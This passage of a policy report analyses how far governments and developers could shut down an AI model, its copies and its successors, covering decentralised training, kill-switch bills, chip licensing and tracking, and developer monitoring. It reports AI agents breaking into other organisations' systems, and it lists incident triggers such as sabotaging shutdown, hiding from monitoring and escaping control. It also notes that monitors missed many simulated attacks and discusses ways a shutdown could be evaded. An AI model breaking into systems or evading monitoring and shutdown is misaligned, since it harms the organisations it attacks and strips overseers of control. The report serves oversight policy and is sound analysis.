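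Communicating less makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart while they train alone. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held for 10,000 sites, they would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Kryś and colleagues say that low-communication training changes how developers can use their chips but does not reduce the number they need.

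### Large developers with several sites

Companies already train models across more than one data centre. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the sites are not public. Closing one building might therefore delay a company's next model without preventing it.

Google DeepMind has since worked on training that continues when a site drops out. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a coordinator that updates the shared weights once a minimum number of chip groups have sent their results, without waiting for the rest. A group that falls behind or fails can rejoin later. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the team trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed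 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. When hardware failed often, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 27% for conventional training. In real training runs, the models scored 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained ones.

The team simulated random, temporary chip failures, whereas a government would choose which sites to shut down and keep them off. If it closed four of eight equal sites, the training run could continue at about half speed, as long as four sites met the required minimum and the coordinator was still running. The method would not help if all eight were closed.

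Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. But Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training out this way, so for some years the largest runs may stay at sites that are easy to find.

### Training by volunteers and small companies

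*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed training run over the open internet with published results. The run trained a 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed in each round, typically with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave.

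Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes. It then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, in 2-bit form, and saved the rest for later rounds. This cut traffic more than 146-fold. Synchronising took 70 seconds a round, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. The model did slightly worse than Llama on several other tests.

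Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have enjoyed using such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. Training Covenant-72B also took only about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is a thousandth of the figure for Grok 4. The 1,000 chips in one building could have trained the model in two weeks. Somebody trying to evade a shutdown would do better to hide one small cluster than to recruit volunteers around the world, as long as the authorities did not find the building.

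Covenant-72B also relied on services that an authority could reach. Participants exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large American internet company, and a blockchain coordinated the work. Newer methods could reduce this dependence. In *SPICE* (2026), machines exchange small parts of their weights directly with several neighbours, and training keeps most of its speed when some links temporarily slow down.

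In Covenant-72B, every participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Macrocosmos, a decentralised AI company, divides the model among participants, so each needs only one chip. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a test of a model with 100 billion weights on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres. Each chip held a slice of the model, compressed its intermediate results from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes, and passed them to the next chip. During the training phases, the chips worked about 65% as fast as they would have side by side.

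Orion-100B was a test of the method and is not a usable model. Macrocosmos stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run used less than a five-hundredth of Covenant-72B's computation. At Orion-100B's speed of 9,000 tokens a second, training on a trillion tokens would take three and a half years. More chips would shorten that, but the company has not yet shown that the method can train a model this large on unreliable home computers.

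In a December 2025 review, Epoch AI concluded that training frontier-scale models over the internet was technically feasible, but that its backers were unlikely to collect enough chips this decade. The largest internet training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

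To judge whether decentralised training networks could last, Epoch AI looked at how much hardware other networks had attracted. A network with the peak throughput of the protein-folding project Folding@home could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. If people invested as much in decentralised AI as they have in Bitcoin mining equipment, about $30 billion, they could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than were used to train Grok 4. But Bitcoin miners earn money, while volunteers training a banned model might have to work for nothing and risk prosecution.

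### Getting the same ability from less computation

A small cluster becomes more useful as researchers find better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A hundredfold reduction would take 4.2 years at 3 times a year, two years at 10 times, and 1.1 years at 60 times. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right.

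They also come from years when large companies were spending heavily on research. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst named You says developers use a lot of their computing on experiments to find out which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before committing to a long and costly run. A shutdown would stop both the experiments and the run, and nobody could check whether a method that works on a small model also works on a huge one.

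However, much research needs little hardware. Macrocosmos ran over 700 experiments on models with 1.5 billion weights, then increased the model size 67-fold within a month. Those experiments were about how to connect machines, so they are weaker evidence about research into making models more capable. Researchers would also still have all their results from before the shutdown, including some they had not yet applied to a large model. Progress might therefore continue at close to its old pace for some months before slowing.

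If losing large experiments doubled the time needed to find each improvement, a yearly factor of 10 would drop to about 3.2, and the hundredfold reduction would take four years instead of two. Barnett worries about surviving models that can do AI research, which would speed up the search. He also expects that governments would have to restrict some research, as well as training, to hold AI back for more than a few months.

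### Learning from another company's model

Distillation can reduce the work of training a successor model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to distill its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
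| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Its post does not include the underlying records or any response from the three companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins, and Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models.

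Even if the allegations are entirely right, distillation cannot replace a training run. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million exchanges yield 16 billion tokens. Covenant-72B's basic training used 1.1 trillion, almost 70 times as many, and its later fine-tuning used 14.8 billion. Sixteen billion tokens are enough to teach a model to reason through a problem or operate a tool, but only if it is already a large trained model. However, the token count can understate the value of some exchanges. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers, and one grade can guide the training of a model that produces its own text.

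If a shutdown cut off access to Claude, the developer of the student model could use another teacher model, though it would still need chips. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Switching to a rival's service might take somewhat longer, because the developer would need new accounts. But the proxy services that resold Claude already offered other frontier models.

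### Improving the open weights that already exist

If nobody can train a successor, a fine-tuned open-weight model may do its job, and fine-tuning is much cheaper than training. Lidin and colleagues used 14.8 billion tokens to turn Covenant-72B into a chatbot, which works out to about 6.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 1.3% of its original training. That would take about 4,400 H100-hours, which the 1,000-chip cluster could finish in an afternoon. At the earlier assumed price of $3 an hour, it would cost about $13,000, not counting failed attempts, staff and data.

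The money mostly pays for a change in how the model uses its knowledge. Covenant-72B's MMLU score rose only from 67.1% to 67.4%, though the test conditions differed slightly. Lidin and colleagues report significant progress in following instructions, where the chatbot scored 64.7%, and in mathematics, where it scored 26.3%. Both scores were higher than those of the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, can improve a model's skills further. The model tries a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which is inference, so scattered machines can share it. The start-up Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training an existing 32-billion-weight model on attempts generated by more than 800 machines. In later tests, INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse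 than the model it started from, so the gain is uncertain. Kryś and colleagues note that the cause may be reinforcement learning more generally and not the scattered hardware.

Home computers can take part in training too. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, computers on home connections generate the attempts and a single data-centre chip does the training. The chip produces a new 9-gigabyte version of the model about every ten minutes. A typical connection would need roughly that long to download it, so Pluralis sends only the changes. A full copy of a trillion-weight model would be over a hundred times larger.

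Many participants can also build a model through small improvements. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came out of a 70-day competition in the summer of 2026, on the same network that had trained Covenant-72B. Participants took the best version so far, trained it further and submitted the result, which replaced the old version if it was reliably better at predicting text. The competition had 2,163 contests and 203 replacements. Shutting down any one participant would have had very little effect on the competition. But a 10-billion-weight model is small, and getting slightly better at predicting text each time is a long way from matching a frontier model.

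### Rivals with their own data centres

These workarounds matter less if the shutdown covers only one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so powering off everything it used would have left at least 85% running. Very large training runs are also becoming common. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Some of those models may share a developer, but closing one company would be unlikely to stop most of them.

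A closed rival may match the stopped model within weeks or may have done so already. Open-weight developers need longer. Epoch AI estimated that they were generally about four months behind in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put their lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The cyber figure is more relevant to a government that shuts down a model because of cyberattacks.

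Both figures describe a period when the closed models were online and improving. If open-weight developers owe part of their speed to distillation, as Anthropic claims, they would slow down once the closed models went offline. Shutting down every leading closed developer might then delay successor models by more than seven months. How much more is unclear, because nobody has separated the effect of distillation from that of the open-weight developers' own research.

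### The training pauses of 2026

No government has ordered a frontier developer to stop training, but OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader, open-ended pause that covered other training of its most capable models.

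AI companies kept releasing new models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its large run. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, just after OpenAI's broader pause began. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. But by 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and of Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

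The releases during the pauses are only weak evidence that the pauses made no difference. The pauses were voluntary, partial and mostly short, and the companies could use the idle chips for other work. The models that came out in those weeks had probably finished most of their training earlier. Epoch AI matches companies' research spending to the models they release one quarter later. With that lag, a shutdown in January might not affect releases until April, unless the authorities also locked the weights of finished models.

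### How much delay a shutdown buys

If a government closes one company's data centres but not its rivals', an equivalent model may be delayed by between zero and about seven months. If the company has no other chips, its own successor will be delayed by at least the length of the closure.

The delay is much longer if nearly all large data centres in every country close. In the table below, an operator still has one cluster and wants to train a model as capable as Grok 4. The operator waits until better methods make this possible in a 100-day run, then trains the model. With 100,000 chips, it is quicker to start almost immediately.

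| Chips in the surviving cluster | Methods improve 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 years | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years | 1.4 years | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 5 months | 4 months |

These figures assume that the operator has the necessary staff and data, learns of every improvement, and stays undiscovered. They also assume that the stopped model needed as much computation as Grok 4. If it had needed five times as much, the operator of the 1,000 chips would have to wait another year and a half at the slowest rate of progress, or another five months at the fastest. Slower research would bring every long delay closer to the figure in the left-hand column.

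For training a successor, the size of the largest surviving cluster therefore matters more than the total number of surviving chips. A government that missed 100,000 chips in a single building could face a successor within five months. If the same number were spread over 12,500 servers, many copies would still be running, but judging by training over the internet so far, no new frontier model would appear for years.

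Clusters of 1,000 or 10,000 chips would begin to matter only if the closure lasted about a year or more. If the data centres reopened after six months, their owners could resume from saved checkpoints and would beat anyone using these small clusters. In a longer closure, an agreement to cap training would have to cover the small clusters as well.

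## Legal powers, chip tracking and proof of deletion

To enforce a shutdown, a government needs authority over the people who run the machines. It also has to find the machines and confirm that they have stopped. Most shutdown laws proposed in 2026 deal with authority, mainly over companies that offer a model as a service.

### Britain's proposed shutdown powers

Eleven MPs supported Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment would require British data centres to install equipment that allows a shutdown and to hold regular emergency exercises. A minister would give operators as much notice of a shutdown as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, a data centre could reopen only once it had taken steps to reduce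 the risk and begun monitoring for further incidents.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said the power would help if somebody used British data centres for cyberattacks or developed superintelligent AI in Britain. His case is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers cannot switch off a copy that somebody else is running, but the operator of the data centre hosting it can.

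In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar emergency power in the House of Lords. The government rejected it on 11 September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that models would still be developed and misused elsewhere. LBC reported that officials were still considering narrower measures.

The government's reason is sound for foreign copies and successors. If the United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, Britain has only part of the remaining 18%. But the government did not answer Miotti's narrower point about attacks launched from British data centres. By the government's reasoning, hardly any country except the United States would have grounds for its own shutdown power.

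An international agreement would answer the government's objection more directly. Prime Minister Andy Burnham later told MPs he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement that lets people intervene when AI systems go wrong, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

The government tabled its own amendment to the Bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's stated purpose is to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, and secondary legislation will set out the details.

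Commentators describe the clause very differently. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. If a British energy company built a tool on an open-weight model, the model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a loss of control over an AI agent. When MPs debated the Bill in late November, the minister could not immediately give an example of such an incident.

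Neither describes a power to order a shutdown, but better information could speed one up. In July, Hugging Face did not know whose model was attacking it, and OpenAI did not know that Hugging Face was investigating the same agents.

### The American AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers.

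The sponsor's text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if its development took more than $100 million worth of computing and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An order under the act could follow if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or escaped its operator's control, or if its unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

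An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by slowing the system or disabling one ability. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check this through audits, operating data or inspections.

The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. That would strongly deter a company earning $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day and might lose less money by paying the fine than by complying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

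Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the attack on Hugging Face and the suspension of Fable 5. Its press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to stop Anthropic's models. But the bill might not have applied in either case. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

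Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. It would meet the revenue test only if officials counted earlier Claude models as the same system. The bill's list of incidents also doesn't include bypassing a model's safeguards.

The bill's supporters cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, compares this capability to brakes, which let people drive faster. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do only the required minimum instead of competing on safety, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

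The sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. This is evidence against the concern, also reported by Reason, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Thierer's doubt about speed is better founded, because an order can come only after the secretary has consulted two other officials and decided that an incident has occurred, and the company has 15 days to report an incident.

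The bill would cover copies of a closed model on the company's own service and probably on a large hosting partner's. Most people who download an open-weight model would be exempt because they earn far less than $500 million from it. The department would review its definitions every year and consider how developers release their weights, so it might widen the law. Lieu's main concern is closed models. He told CNBC in August that they were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

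The bill gives no explicit power to stop the training of a successor.

### The EU's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks in which the developer can offer its own commitments. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

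Foreign developers must comply if they offer a model in the EU, but the order covers only the European market. An American company could cut off its customers in Paris and keep serving customers in Chicago from the same servers. A recall works well for a hosted service, which the developer can close, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

Many derivatives also fall outside the Commission's rules for model developers. Under its July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. The fine-tuning that turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot took 1.3% of the computation used in its original training. National authorities can order a company to withdraw a risky product built on a derivative, but only after they find the company.

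| Measure | Closed service | Open-weight copies | Servers abroad | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel amendment | Where it runs in British data centres | In British data centres | No | Proposed without government support |
| Clement-Jones amendment | Yes, in an emergency | Unclear | Unclear | Refused by the government |
| British government's clause | Information and testing, no known shutdown power | May cover the developer, not the copies | May cover foreign developers | Added by the Lords; debated by MPs in late November |
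| US AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, for the largest companies | Rarely | Probably, if a covered company runs them | In a House committee at the end of November |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for European users | Can stop official distribution, not recover copies | Only for services offered in the EU | In force |

### Chips that need permission to run

All of these laws depend on someone obeying an order, but a chip with an embedded off-switch would stop by itself unless it kept receiving permission to run. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, proposed such "operating licences" in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

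The licences rely on digital signatures. An authority holds a secret key, and every chip contains a matching public key that can check the authority's signature but cannot produce one. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority. The authority replies with a licence, which is a signed message containing that number and a limit on how long, or for how many operations, the chip may run. The random number makes each licence valid only once. When the licence runs out and no new one arrives, the chip stops.

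James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which thousands of independent circuits in each chip check these licences. Versions of the underlying technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need to be much more resistant to tampering.

With this method, the authority can stop a chip without finding it. It only has to stop renewing the licence, whether the chip is in Virginia or in an undeclared building abroad. How quickly the chips stop depends on the length of the licence. If licences last 30 days and their renewal dates are evenly spread, half the chips would still be running 15 days after renewals stopped. One-day licences would stop every chip within a day, but a breakdown of the licensing service lasting more than a day would also stop all the lawful work on those chips.

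The switch stops whole chips, so to shut down one model, the authority would need to know whose chips were running it, and any other work on those chips would stop too. Other governments might object to a switch controlled from Washington. CNAS says that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in all of those chips.

Factories have to build these circuits into new chips, so the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents sold by the middle of 2026 would never have them. Suppose every chip sold after that had a switch, capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, and no old chips wore out. The older chips would still provide 30% of the world's capacity after one year and 9% after two. At eight chips per instance, they could still run almost 4 million compressed instances of a trillion-weight model.

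### Checking where chips are

Location checks are less ambitious and much closer to wide use. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a random number and measures how long the chip takes to sign and return it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, in less than 38 milliseconds.

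Network congestion can delay a chip's reply, making the chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in the right region, though a slow reply alone does not prove that it has moved. The method also cannot identify which building the chip is in or which model it is running.

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December, congressional negotiators agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting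 out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are.

Nvidia's announcement suggests that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate. The Act's requirement would apply to exports, so it would not cover chips that buyers already have. Companies can add tracking software to some of those chips, but an owner who obtained them illegally has little reason to install it.

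Tracking could still help a great deal with a shutdown. Epoch AI's list of known data centres covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. An authority could use a register of chip locations to find much of the rest and tell inspectors which buildings to visit.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from such a register. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate is 140,000, enough for 17,500 servers with eight chips each. The range is wide because smugglers do not report sales, so researchers have to rely on sources such as news reports and advertisements.

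Prosecutions reveal only part of the trade. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in the $160 million smuggling case that Gomes cites. That case involved an estimated 5,300 chips, or 4% of the middle estimate for 2024, although the period it covers only partly overlaps with that year.

Investigations can also be slow. Commerce Department agents spent months looking into Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of helping to supply China with restricted chips. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, according to a New York Times report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which restricts exports to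 them. The allegations remain unproven. The listing limits what Megaspeed can buy but does not switch off the chips it already has.

Even perfect prosecution would therefore be too slow for an emergency. But it could keep down the number of hidden chips beforehand, which would lower the maximum number of copies that could run after a shutdown.

### Consolidating chips under international inspection

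Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants to address hidden chips by moving nearly all AI chips to places that inspectors can monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Barnett and Brian Abeyta, sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Members would locate their AI chips, move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared data centre, and let inspectors check how it was being used. The draft would also cap the computation used in training and restrict research into more efficient methods.

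The proposal would be most effective against successors. At the training speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 100 years to repeat GPT-4's training computation and about 2,500 years to repeat Grok 4's. Better methods would shorten these times, so the draft also covers research.

Copies are harder to control, which fits Barnett's view that inference is harder to restrain than training. A server with eight H100s can run a compressed trillion-weight model, so a cluster at the 16-chip limit could run two instances without being in a declared data centre. A lower limit would catch more of these clusters but would also subject many more small companies and universities to inspection. The limit therefore makes more sense for delaying new models than for eliminating one that has already spread.

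States may refuse inspection. China and the United States might each suspect the other's inspectors of studying its military systems. A government that believed it was ahead in AI would also have a reason to refuse. If one major power refused, the others might hesitate to stop their own training.

MIRI's answer depends on both powers coming to fear advanced AI more than they fear each other. A country might also accept inspection in return for access to chips, but American policy in late 2026 leaves the United States less to offer. By May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had been delivered, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. A country loses less by refusing inspection if it cannot buy the best chips either way. The United States could still offer to resume sales in exchange for inspection,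 but the defence bill may largely remove that option by banning sales of the most advanced chips.

Even if only the United States put all its data centres under inspection, the inspections would cover around 72% of the world's AI computing power. However, a Chinese or Gulf cluster of 100,000 chips would be enough to train a successor.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a known data centre has lost power. It is harder to confirm that one model has stopped while others keep running on the same chips. Nobody can currently confirm that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted.

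A developer can show that it has a file by producing it, but it has no comparable way to show that it doesn't have one. Copying a file leaves no mark on the original, and inspectors could search every disk in a data centre without learning whether somebody has a copy on a portable drive at home. OpenAI had every reason to look for the last known checkpoint of its research model, yet took ten days to find it in its own storage.

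Inspectors can recognise an exact copy of a model by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A derivative has a different hash, so inspectors would have to compare its weights with the original's or test how it behaves. To rule out a successor trained on the model's outputs, they would also need to examine the training data.

Regulators have already had to accept weaker evidence. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The threat of a perjury charge gives a company with known managers a good reason to tell the truth, but it does not help with an anonymous person who has downloaded the weights.

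Developers could make deletion easier to check by keeping a model's weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chips that run it. If the only key were in tamper-resistant hardware, destroying the key would make all the encrypted copies useless at once. Inspectors would have to supervise the process from the start of training to know that no unencrypted copy existed. The method cannot work for an open-weight model, because the developer has published the weights.

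The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown order, rather than delete them, so that investigators could study them. The company could therefore reverse a shutdown under the bill in minutes if officials allowed it or if security failed.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

Unauthorised copies can run on rented chips, so cloud companies are well placed to find them. These companies know who pays for an account and how many chips it uses, but usually not which model the customer runs.

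American rules on cloud customers deal mainly with China and large amounts of computing. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. Since 19 November 2026, a separate rule has required licences for certain chip shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

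The November rule is unusual because it covers chips an operator has already bought, though it regulates the operator rather than the chip. It gives cloud companies a strong reason to find out who their largest customers are, which should make it harder to train a successor on rented hardware. A customer with eight chips would probably not count as a significant user and could still run a copy. Lowering the threshold would mean checking many more people, most of them doing ordinary work.

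Even without new rules, an order to the largest cloud companies could stop many small copies, including those on about a third of the exposed Ollama servers that SentinelLABS counted.

### Developers' own emergency procedures

Developers can act faster than governments because they control the software that runs their models. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has used an AI system to read its agents' reasoning and alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Axios reports that OpenAI wants to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems.

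On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours after the alert. The new rule would have required them to start about five hours earlier. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

An automatic shutdown still depends on the monitor detecting a problem. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, so these rates may not apply to ordinary misbehaviour. A more sensitive monitor would catch more problems but also interrupt more harmless work.

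Companies that use AI agents can also buy their own off switch. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells one that stops a single request, an agent or a company's whole account, and blocks the passwords and keys an agent needs. This could stop an agent that relies on the customer's systems, but it would not affect another copy of the same model at a different company.

The table sorts the technical measures by how close they are to use. "Prototype" means parts of the system work, but nobody has deployed the whole system.

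| Measure | Stage in December 2026 | Copies | Derivatives | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts and revoking keys | Deployed | On the developer's service | Those the developer hosts | No direct effect |
| Developers' monitoring and pauses | Deployed, but not fully automatic | On the developer's chips | Those the developer runs | Can pause the developer's own training |
| Checks on cloud customers | Partly deployed | Mostly misses small users | Mostly misses small users | Can expose large rented clusters |
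| Location checks | Early deployment | Show where chips are, not what they run | Same as copies | Can help find large clusters |
| Embedded off-switch | Prototype | Stops those on equipped chips | Stops those on equipped chips | Stops training on equipped chips |
| Consolidation under inspection | Proposed | Misses clusters below the limit | Misses clusters below the limit | Prevents large training runs in member states |
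| Proof that every copy is gone | No known method | None | None | None |

### The cost of stopping lawful services

Measures with wider reach also interrupt more lawful work. Closing an account affects one customer, while an off-switch or a power cut stops everything running on the chips. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials writing its rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

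An earlier version can make a shutdown much less disruptive, as Opus 4.8 seems to have done when Fable 5 went offline, but only if the data centres that run the earlier version stay on.

Suppose a five-day shutdown would cost lawful users $50 million a day, or $250 million in total, and the cyberattack it is meant to prevent would cause $1 billion in damage. If the shutdown would prevent all the damage, it is worth ordering when the chance of an attack is above 25%. If it would prevent only 57% of the damage because activity resumes elsewhere, the chance has to be above about 44%.

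Cyberattacks can cause losses on this scale. Marks & Spencer lost around £300 million in profit after an attack stopped its online orders for weeks, and another attack closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, according to Miller. A threat to many lives would justify a much more expensive shutdown, even if the threat were less likely and the shutdown only partly worked.

The calculation should also include what defenders would lose. Smith mentions that somebody used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. If a shutdown took such tools away for a month, defenders would find fewer flaws, while attackers with their own copies of an open-weight model could keep looking.

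A shutdown law can discourage model releases even if nobody ever uses it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She attributes this to regulation, though the percentages do not show how much any one law contributed. A narrow power to stop a named model in an emergency would probably discourage fewer releases than broad testing requirements, because most developers would never receive an order.
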